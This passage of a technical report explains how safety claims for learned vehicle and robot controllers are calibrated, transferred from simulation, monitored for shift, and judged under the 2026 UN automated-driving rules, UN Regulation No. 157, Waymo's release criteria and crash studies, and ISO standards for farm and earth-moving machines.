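where κ measures how strongly a change in the radius feeds back, through the car's plan, into the pedestrian's path. If r is 2 m, q is 0.8 m and κ is 0.5, switching to 0.8 m at once would be unsafe to certify, because pedestrians might then deviate by up to 0.8 + 0.5 × 1.2 = 1.4 m. A radius of 1.2 m satisfies the rule exactly, since 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.8 = 1.2. The developer collects new data at 1.2 m and repeats the process.

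In a simulation with one car and one pedestrian, the target was for the pedestrian to stay within the predicted region in 90% of runs. The step-limited method met this target throughout, while the region's radius shrank to about 0.78 m. When the developers recalibrated without allowing for the pedestrian's reaction, coverage fell to near zero in the early rounds. Coverage was also near zero when they kept the first calibration, with a radius of about 0.54 m.

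The simulated pedestrian moves away from the car, so many departures from the predicted path may have been harmless, and near-zero coverage does not mean a collision in almost every run. In a second simulation, with one controlled drone among five others, none of the four methods had a collision in the evaluation runs, probably because the other drones had learned to avoid collisions, according to Mirzaeedodangeh and colleagues. The step-limited method still cut the radius from 8 m to about 1 m and raised the task reward from about 1.6 to 2.68.

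The guarantee requires a starting controller that is already safe and a κ large enough to cover real reactions. It also assumes that a small change in the car's plan causes only a small change in how people respond. A pedestrian who waits for a car doing 30 km/h but crosses in front of one doing 29 violates that assumption.

### When the developer updates the controller

Updating a controller can invalidate a safety result even when nobody else reacts to the change. For example, a safety filter may use a bound on model error that the developer measured under the old controller. The filter changes the commands, so the vehicle visits different states, where the model may be much less accurate.

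Mirzaeedodangeh and colleagues give an extreme example in their 2026 paper. A point must stay at or above zero, and the model has the direction of the command reversed. The original controller happens to push the point away from the limit. The developer records the model error and builds a filter with a margin for it. In the model, positive commands move the point away from the limit, so the filter issues them, but in reality they drive the point across it. With the paper's numbers, every run is safe under the original controller and unsafe under the filtered one.

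Their remedy resembles the pedestrian rule. The new error bound must cover the old one plus the most that changing the controller could add. They tested this remedy in a simulated maze with 17 round obstacles, using 500 evaluation runs for each update and a target of 90%.

| How the developer sets the error bound | Runs with the model error inside the bound | Safe runs |
|---|---|---|
| Once, before the first update | 66.8% | 100% |
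| Anew each time, without an allowance for the change | 87.2% | 100% |
| Anew each time, with the allowance | 99.8% | 100% |

The first two methods remained safe even though their guarantee no longer held, so the experiment does not show that the allowance prevented any collisions. On a pendulum, a single calibration was enough. The allowance is also hard to use for long runs because, under the general formula, it grows exponentially with the horizon.

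For a simple vehicle, though, it can be small. Suppose a new network's correction for the crop-row robot differs from the old network's by at most 5 mm at any position, and the old network follows u = −0.2e. Under the same pushes, the two robots' positions then differ by at most 0.005/0.2 = 0.025 m. If the old network stayed within 0.32 m in 299 test rows, the new one would have stayed within 0.345 m in the same rows. The 1% result therefore carries over to the new network with a tolerance of 5 cm, without new trials. For a network that steers from images, the developer would have to bound the difference over every possible image, so new trials are usually the only practical option.

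### From simulation to the real vehicle

Testers also have to transfer safety results from a simulator to the real system. Sangeerth and Jagtap (2025) report in *Quantification of Sim2Real Gap via Neural Simulation Gap Function* that Akella, Ubellacker and Ames (2023) expressed the gap between the two as a single number with a probabilistic guarantee. That number has to cover the worst case, so a robot that slips only in sharp turns gets the same large allowance when it drives straight.

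A gap function γ(x, u) gives a separate allowance for each state x and command u. Calculating and using one takes five steps:

1. Choose a grid of states and commands.
2. From each grid point, run both systems for one time step and record the difference between their next states.
3. Fit a function that is at least as large as every recorded difference.
4. Add an allowance for the points between those on the grid, based on how quickly the difference can change.
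5. Treat γ as a disturbance bound, and design or verify the controller for every next state within γ of the model's prediction.

Sangeerth and Jagtap represent γ with a neural network. One of their tests used a robot with Mecanum wheels, which let it move in any direction. In the detailed simulator Gazebo, a controller designed with a simple formula hit an obstacle, while one designed with the gap function reached its target. But the allowance was very large. With the paper's constants, step 4 alone adds about 0.2 m per time step, during which the robot can move at most 0.3 m along either axis.

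That method assumes that the simulator gives the same result every time. In *Towards Certified Sim-to-Real Transfer via Stochastic Simulation-Gap Functions*, Sangeerth, Lavaei and Jagtap (2026) ran a controller based on an earlier, deterministic gap function 1,000 times from the same starting state in a Gazebo simulation with random noise. The robot, a small two-wheeled TurtleBot, collided in 44 runs. A new controller, based on a gap function that allows for the noise, had no collisions in 1,000 runs.

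By the zero-failure rule, the second result supports a collision rate of at most 0.3% from that starting state. The paper's theoretical guarantee of 95.95% is instead the confidence that γ covers the gap between the formula and the simulator's average next state. It leads to a claim about the average trajectory, which can be safe even when individual runs are not. For example, if half the runs pass 0.4 m to the left of a row's centre and half pass 0.4 m to the right, the average trajectory follows the centre exactly.

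With the paper's time step of 0.01 seconds and top speed of 1, the robot moves at most 0.01 units of distance per step, yet the gap function allows an error of about 0.112. No controller could hold a course against an error that large at every step. An assessor would also need an explanation of these printed figures before accepting the 95.95%.

In both papers, the gap is between a formula and a simulator, and Sangeerth and colleagues leave measurements on real vehicles to later work. Their procedure would be difficult to repeat on a physical robot because, at the spacing they state, a regular grid over the TurtleBot's positions and headings needs about 13 million starting states.

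### A change of terrain

Results from one surface are weak evidence about another unless someone measures the difference. For example, the slippery-ramp test by Mestres and colleagues used noise data from the same course.

For the crop-row robot, the tester can measure the residual, the difference between the robot's actual movement and the model's prediction, during ordinary trials without a grid. Suppose the robot records its largest residual in each of 299 rows, and the largest of all is 0.058 m. With 95% confidence, at least 99% of rows on that field have no residual above this value. The worst-case proof covers residuals up to 0.06 m, so in those rows the robot stays within 0.3 m. The maze experiment suggests that this holds only for the controller used in the trials, because another one might steer harder and slip more.

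Counting clean rows would support the same 1% limit, but the residuals also show that only 2 mm of reserve remains. The tester can compare them with residuals from the next field, where a single residual of 0.07 m would show that the proof no longer applies.

Wheel slip is easier to handle as a share of the steering command. If wet soil removes a share s of each correction, a robot at its limit corrects by 0.06 × (1 − s) metres. This cancels a push of 0.05 m only if s is at most one-sixth, or about 17%. With a tolerance of 5 cm, the balance point 0.05/(0.2 × (1 − s)) may be as far out as 0.35 m, which allows slip of up to about 29%.

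The developer can then declare the robot fit for soils with up to 17% slip, and the operator can check the slip on each new field by commanding a few known corrections and measuring the resulting movement. A physical limit like this is far easier to verify than a divergence of 0.05. This one covers only slip, so stronger wind or a new crop variety needs a separate limit.

### Detecting a shift during operation

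If the robot can detect that conditions have left the declared range, it can stop or hand over to a simpler controller. Until it detects the change, it operates without a valid guarantee, so the safety claim must account for the detection delay.

Watching for failures is slow. Suppose the failure rate rises from 1% to 3% of rows. A cumulative-sum test adds up the evidence for the higher rate after each row, resets to zero whenever the total becomes negative, and raises an alarm when the total passes a threshold. For a test tuned to the right shift, the average delay is roughly

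ln(average number of observations between false alarms) / divergence per observation

If the operator accepts one false alarm in 10,000 rows, the delay is about 700 rows, of which about 21 fail.

Residuals arrive ten times a second and reveal a shift much sooner. If a slope adds 2 cm to each Gaussian push, the divergence is 0.08 per step. With one false alarm per 100 hours, the average delay before detection is about 19 seconds. Accepting one false alarm per hour shortens it only to about 13 seconds. But the slope also moves the robot's average position to 0.1 m off the line, and over 19 seconds the chance of an error beyond 0.35 m can be as high as 26%. The alarm helps limit further harm, but it comes too late to keep that chance within a limit of 1% per row.

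A hard bound allows a faster response, because a single push above 0.05 m shows that the dry-field assumption is wrong. A robot that started within 0.25 m of the line will still be within that distance just before the push. A push of 0.08 m can then take it to 0.28 m, and further pushes of the same size can take it to 0.304, 0.323, 0.339 and 0.351 m. If the robot measures each push accurately, it has to stop in less than 0.1 seconds to stay within the strict limit, or in less than 0.4 seconds with a tolerance of 5 cm. This alarm comes too late for a robot that takes half a second to halt, so the operator has to check the soil before the robot enters the row.

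## How regulators and developers decide that a vehicle is safe enough

Proofs and trials can show that a controller stays within a limit, but someone has to set the limit first. For self-driving road vehicles, a United Nations body called the World Forum for Harmonization of Vehicle Regulations (WP.29) does much of that work. On 24 June 2026, it adopted the first global rules for automated driving systems. They cover systems that do the whole driving task within an operational design domain, from motorway systems that can hand control back to a driver to driverless taxis.

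### Two legal instruments and a guidance document

Inside Global Tech's *UN Regulation and GTR on Automated Driving Systems* (2026) compares the two legal forms of the rules. A UN Regulation, under a 1958 agreement, binds those that apply it, including the EU, Japan and South Korea, and they recognise each other's approvals. A Global Technical Regulation is a template under a 1998 agreement that includes the United States, China and Canada. Each country decides whether to put it into national law.

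The binding regulation, No. 185, will enter into force around 30 January 2027 unless more than a fifth of the parties to the 1958 agreement object. The United Nations (2026) gave them six months to do so in a notice dated 30 July. The Straits Times' *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars, says UN* (2026) also gave January 2027 as the date for the rules to take effect, but UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* expected them to do so in roughly a month.

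The template has no such waiting period. It entered the UN's registry on 24 June, with twelve parties in favour and three abstaining, according to the session report in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026). But it has no legal effect on manufacturers until a country acts on it. The United States had no federal safety rule for automated driving systems as of May 2026. China is writing mandatory standards that are based on the template but have more detailed technical requirements, according to Xinhua's *China co-develops first global technical regulation for automated driving systems* (2026).

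A guidance document will explain how to interpret both texts. According to GlobalAutoRegs' *Proposal for Guidance and Interpretation document on Global Technical Regulation* (2026), the responsible working party reviewed a revised draft in September 2026 and sent it to WP.29 for discussion in November and possible adoption in March 2027. The binding regulation may therefore be in force for a month or more before the guidance is official.

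### What a manufacturer has to show

Under the new rules, a manufacturer needs a safety management system, which is a set of procedures for finding hazards, controlling changes and learning from incidents. The manufacturer must test the vehicle in simulation, on a track and on public roads, and show that its simulation tools are credible. It then presents the results in a safety case. An authority or designated assessor reviews the safety case and checks whether the chosen scenarios cover reasonably foreseeable conditions. After release, the manufacturer must monitor the vehicles and report significant safety events. Each vehicle must also carry a data recorder.

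The UK Department for Transport's consultation paper *Automated Vehicles* (2026) quotes the draft regulation's central requirement that the system provide safety "at least equivalent to that of a competent and careful human driver".

A standard based on careful drivers is stricter than one based on the average driver, because the average includes people who are drunk, tired or looking at their phones. Suppose careful drivers cover 90% of all miles and have one injury crash per million miles, while other drivers have 19. The average is then 2.8 per million miles. An automated system with two injury crashes per million miles would have a rate 29% lower than the average driver's but twice that of a careful driver.

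Nobody has measured the careful driver's crash rate in a way that regulators agree on. The draft guidance, summarised in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document*, leaves manufacturers to explain how they determine and apply the careful-driver standard, and does not presume that any one approach is best. One approach compares the system with a model of a reference driver, and another checks whether the system shows the behaviours expected of a good driver.

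The UK government has chosen to judge a vehicle's safety by its behaviour. Its ten draft principles say, for example, that a vehicle should respond to hazards proactively and adapt to road and weather conditions. The Dutch vehicle authority is considering a similar method for lane-keeping systems, which would have to drive as well as someone good enough to start training as a driving examiner.

The Department for Transport believes that vehicles that drive carefully will also crash less. This is reasonable for human drivers, since a learner who handles a roundabout well can almost certainly recognise a pedestrian in an unusual coat. A neural network may handle the roundabout but fail to recognise the pedestrian, as the drop in success rates on altered simulator routes suggests. An examiner who sees good driving on a sample of roads therefore learns less about a network than about a person.

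### Why the rules set no single pass mark

The new rules rely more on the safety management system, the safety case and monitoring than on "strict test methods and pass/fail criteria", according to a report reproduced in GlobalAutoRegs' *Information on the amendments introduced in the draft a new United Nations* (2026). They do include some fixed numbers. For example, an amendment proposed in May 2026 and listed by GlobalAutoRegs sets a deceleration of 4 m/s² for certain fallback manoeuvres and requires images from seven seconds before to seven seconds after a recorded event.

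The Department for Transport considered a numerical target, such as a fixed percentage fewer collisions than human drivers, but left it out of its draft for three main reasons. British trials are too small to produce statistically significant results in the short to medium term. A fair human benchmark is hard to find because risk varies between road types and some local collision records are unreliable. Collision counts are available only after the vehicles are in use, which is too late to inform the decision to authorise them.

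The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022), an earlier set of EU rules for driverless vehicles, defines unreasonable risk as a higher overall risk than that of a manually driven vehicle in comparable services and situations. The manufacturer proposes the acceptance criteria, but a footnote in the technical annex gives an indicative figure of one death per ten million hours of operation. By the zero-failure rule, showing with 95% confidence that vehicles meet that figure would take 30 million hours without a death, or about 3.4 years for a fleet of 1,000 vehicles running day and night.

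The European Transport Safety Council (ETSC) objects to acceptance criteria based on old national averages. It wants criteria that use recent accident data for the area and service concerned, and that require a higher level of safety than is already achieved there. An automated parking system that moves at walking pace in a car park, for example, should cause almost no deaths, so a limit based on the average for all roads would let it be far more dangerous than the drivers it replaces.

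### The lane-keeping regulation and its numbers

UN Regulation No. 157, adopted in 2020, takes a more numerical approach. It covers automated lane keeping on motorways and similar roads, and originally applied only up to 60 km/h. A copy in the legal database Lexploria includes a table of minimum time gaps to the vehicle ahead, which rise from 1.0 second at 7.2 km/h to 1.6 seconds (26.7 m) at 60 km/h.

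This is effectively a margin function, with h equal to the actual gap minus the required gap. An inspector can measure h with a laser scanner without knowing anything about the network.

However, a fixed gap relies on unstated assumptions about braking and response time. If the vehicle ahead can brake at 8 m/s² and the automated car at 5 m/s², a gap of 26.7 m is enough at 60 km/h only if the automated car starts to brake within about a second. If worn tyres reduce its braking to 4 m/s², it has just under 0.6 seconds. *Analysis of draft EU ADS Performance Requirements* (2021) proposes calculating the minimum distance from the response time and the assumed braking of both vehicles. This makes the assumptions explicit, but someone still has to choose the values.

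For a slower car that cuts in, Regulation No. 157 sets a threshold for the time to collision at the moment the car enters the lane. The automated vehicle must avoid a collision if this time is greater than

v / (2 × 6) + 0.35 seconds

where v is the difference in speed in metres per second. The duty applies only if the other car holds its speed and its sideways movement has been visible for at least 0.72 seconds.

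The formula allows 0.35 seconds before braking begins, followed by braking at 6 m/s². If the difference in speed is 10 m/s, the gap shrinks by 3.5 m during the delay and 8.3 m during braking, or 11.8 m in all. The vehicle therefore fails if it collides after a cut-in at 12 m, but a collision after a cut-in at 11 m may be excusable.

An annex also describes a model of a competent driver for sorting scenarios into preventable and unpreventable. The model driver notices a cut-in when the other car has moved 0.375 m sideways, then takes 0.4 seconds to assess the risk and another 0.75 seconds to start braking. Braking then builds up over 0.6 seconds to 0.774 g, or about 7.6 m/s². The automated system has to avoid any collision that the model driver would have avoided.

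Fixed limits give every manufacturer the same test, so two laboratories should reach the same verdict. They also protect the public from a manufacturer that sets itself an easy target. But they cover only the situations that the regulators wrote down, and a developer can tune a controller to pass the test. A car that handles every cut-in at 12 m may still overlook a pedestrian behind a van. For conditions without a specific limit, Regulation No. 157 uses the "competent and careful human driver" as the standard.

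A safety case can cover hazards that no regulator anticipated and be tailored to a city taxi or a motorway lorry. Its quality depends on the manufacturer's honesty and the assessor's skill, because the manufacturer chooses the claims, scenarios and evidence. The obvious compromise is to keep numerical limits for common situations with simple physics, such as following another vehicle or responding to a cut-in, and use a safety case for the rest. China's plan to add detailed requirements to the global template would move towards this arrangement. FIA's *First UN Global Regulations on Automated Driving Systems Adopted*, a statement by the international motoring federation, describes the UN rules as the start of an evolving framework.

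### How Waymo approves a software release

Waymo published twelve acceptance criteria for new software in a 2025 paper, *Determining Absence of Unreasonable Risk*. They include driving performance as well as engineering matters such as system safety and cybersecurity. The company itself reviews each release candidate and decides whether the remaining risk is acceptable.

Collision avoidance testing puts the software into simulated conflicts and compares it with a model of an attentive driver. The model represents a driver who is never impaired and always has their eyes on the conflict, so it's a stricter standard than the average driver. In 2022, Waymo reported results for 16 reconstructed fatal crashes in which its simulated vehicle replaced the road user who had to respond to someone else's mistake. The model driver avoided 10 of the crashes (62.5%) and Waymo's software avoided 12 (75%).

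Such a test resembles the cut-in rule in Regulation No. 157. For each scenario, h is the clearance to the other road user, and ε is zero if any contact counts as a failure. Developers choose difficult scenarios, so they would have to reweight the failures, as in importance sampling, to get an exit probability for normal driving.

Another criterion, predicted collision risk, is how often a vehicle running the new software is likely to crash in service. This is closer to the probability bound in the formal criterion. If the prediction is an expected number of crashes per million miles, it is an upper bound on the probability of at least one crash over that distance. An assessor would need the prediction's central value and its uncertainty, including the uncertainty from the simulator.

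The engineering criteria have no direct counterpart in the formal criterion. Secure software updates, for example, do not bound a controller's violation depth, but without them an attacker could replace the controller that passed the test. The twelve criteria therefore cover more than any bound on h, although outsiders cannot check a release decision based on them as easily as a published limit.

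### What Waymo's crash record shows

Waymo's researchers have published several comparisons with human drivers. One, by Kusano and colleagues (2024), covered 7.1 million miles without a human driver. According to the summary in *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026), Waymo had about 0.6 crashes with any reported injury per million miles, 80% below the human benchmark of 2.8. Its rate of police-reported crashes was 55% below the benchmark.

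The 80% reduction is based on about four crashes, or 0.6 per million miles, compared with about 20 expected for human drivers over the same distance. Even if the human rate were known exactly, the 95% interval for the reduction would run from 49% to 95%.

A 2025 study in *Traffic Injury Prevention* extended the comparison to 56.7 million miles, up to January 2025, and divided the crashes into eleven types. Crashes between vehicles at intersections fell the most. Those with a reported injury were 96% less frequent than for human drivers (95% confidence interval 87% to 99%), and those in which an airbag deployed were 91% less frequent (76% to 98%). The Department for Transport also cites reductions in injury crashes of 92% with pedestrians, 82% with cyclists and 82% with motorcyclists.

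The cited reduction in crashes with serious injuries is 85%. Such crashes are rare, so this figure is much less precise than the one for intersections. For example, if human drivers would have had 13 serious crashes and the fleet had two, the reduction would be 85%, but its 95% interval would run from 44% to 98%.

*Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) reports a comparison of insurance claims over 25.3 million miles in San Francisco, Phoenix, Los Angeles and Austin. Waymo had 88% fewer property damage claims and 92% fewer bodily injury claims than human drivers overall. The reductions were still 86% and 90% when the comparison was limited to drivers of recent cars with modern assistance systems, so newer safety equipment in human-driven cars explains little of the difference.

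*Where ADS Crashes Differ* compares the mix of crash types for driverless vehicles with the mix for human drivers, using reports from all companies required to file them. This method needs no mileage data. It cannot show that driverless vehicles crash less often, but the results fit the large reductions in intersection and single-vehicle crashes that Waymo's researchers found.

Together, these comparisons are good evidence that Waymo's past software had fewer injury crashes than average human drivers in the places it served. The researchers worked for Waymo or used its data, which is a reason for independent checks, though crash reports and insurance claims are harder to adjust than simulation results. The studies compare Waymo with the average driver, so they do not directly test whether it meets the "competent and careful" standard.

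Crash rates over the full 56.7 million miles are weaker evidence about the next release, because they average over many software versions and can hide a bad one. Suppose one version drove 5 million of those miles and had 2.8 injury crashes per million miles, the same as human drivers, while all the others had 0.5. The overall rate would be 0.7, still 75% below the human benchmark.

Safety results from one place may not carry over to another. Under the UK's tenth draft principle, comparisons with human drivers should use data from comparable locations and circumstances. For example, a car's success at intersections in Phoenix does not show how it will handle a narrow country lane in Wales, where traffic drives on the left.

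### Autonomous farm and earth-moving machines

Regulation No. 185 covers passenger vehicles, goods vehicles and quadricycles, as listed by GlobalAutoRegs (2026). The list does not include farm tractors or earth-moving machines, which two international standards cover.

Two ISO standards for field machines cover the work site as well as the controller. ISO 18497 applies to partly automated and autonomous farm machinery. Since 2024 it has had four parts, on design principles, obstacle protection, autonomous operating zones, and verification and validation. ISO 17757 applies to autonomous earth-moving and mining machines, and treats the machine as part of a larger system that includes positioning, perception, communications, a supervisory system and control of access to the site.

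A fixed obstacle test can be a poor check on learned perception. A draft of ISO 18497 defined a barrel-shaped object that a machine had to detect reliably. In 2016, Steen, Christiansen and colleagues trained a neural network to find this barrel. In row crops, the network reached a precision of 99.9%, but it did not detect people or other obstacles that looked very different from the barrel. They concluded that the barrel test could not ensure safety for a machine that relied on cameras. Tests of the crop-row robot should therefore include people of different sizes, in different clothes and postures, some partly hidden by plants.

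Low speed makes the task easier. A robot that moves at 1 m/s, takes half a second to react and brakes at 2 m/s² stops in 0.75 m. A car that moves at 50 km/h, has the same reaction time and brakes at 5 m/s² needs about 26 m. The robot's camera can therefore be much less capable.

A fence reduces how often people enter the robot's path. Suppose that on an open field someone enters the path once in 100 working hours, and the robot fails to stop for one person in 1,000. It then hits someone about once in 100,000 hours. If a fence cuts entries to one in 10,000 hours, the robot hits someone about once in ten million hours without any improvement to its network.

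This calculation assumes that the detector works equally well on everyone who enters. But most people inside a fence may be mechanics crouching beside the machine, and the detector may recognise them less reliably than someone walking upright. The test also has to include the gate, because a worker who props it open cancels its benefit.

Fences matter even more in mines, where a loaded haul truck can weigh several hundred tonnes and may travel much faster than a field robot. Low speed offers little protection there, so the site has to keep people and autonomous trucks apart.

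Neither a fence nor a low speed protects the crops, so the crop-row robot still needs its limit on lateral error.

### How the formal criterion compares with the documents

The five parameters of the acceptance criterion, and its assumptions about disturbances, appear in these documents only in part.

| Element | UN rules of 2026 | Regulation No. 157 | What the manufacturer still has to choose |
|---|---|---|---|
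| Margin h | Avoid collisions, obey traffic law, keep control | Following distance and time to collision | A measurable quantity for each general duty |
| Tolerance ε | No general figure | Zero for collisions classed as avoidable | How close a near miss may come |
| Horizon K | Monitoring throughout service | One manoeuvre | The trip, hour or distance for each claim |
| Allowed probability p | No unreasonable risk, judged against a competent and careful driver | No rate for ordinary driving | A rate for each severity of harm |
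| Confidence 1−β | No general figure | No general figure | The number of trials and the statistical method |
| Disturbances | Reasonably foreseeable conditions in the operational design domain | Stated behaviour of the other vehicle in a cut-in | Ranges for weather, grip, sensor errors and other road users |

The machinery standards mainly affect the last row, because a fenced operating zone limits which people and vehicles the controller can encounter. The operator shares responsibility for maintaining that limit.

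ε and β receive the least attention. For collisions, ε = 0 is the natural choice, but a safety case may also claim that a car keeps 1.5 m from cyclists, and then has to say whether 1.45 m counts as a failure. Without β, a manufacturer could report 50 clean trials and 5,000 clean trials in the same words, although at 95% confidence the first supports a failure rate of at most 5.8% and the second of at most 0.06%.

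To turn "competent and careful" into numbers, someone must choose a crash rate for the careful driver. At the rate assumed earlier, one injury crash per million miles, p is about one in 100,000 for a ten-mile trip. With β at 5%, the zero-failure rule then requires one unchanged version of the software to drive three million miles without an injury crash.

In early 2026, Waymo's fleet was driving three million miles every five or six days. A manufacturer can therefore check the injury rate of a widely deployed release within about a week by monitoring it in service, although passengers and other road users bear the risk in the meantime. Before release, the manufacturer has to rely on simulation, track tests and fewer road miles.

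The manufacturer also has to decide in advance how many injury crashes will make it withdraw the new version. Over three million miles, a version that exactly meets the limit has three injury crashes on average, and seven or more only about 3% of the time. Seven would therefore be a defensible threshold. With a threshold of four, the manufacturer would withdraw such a version about 35% of the time.
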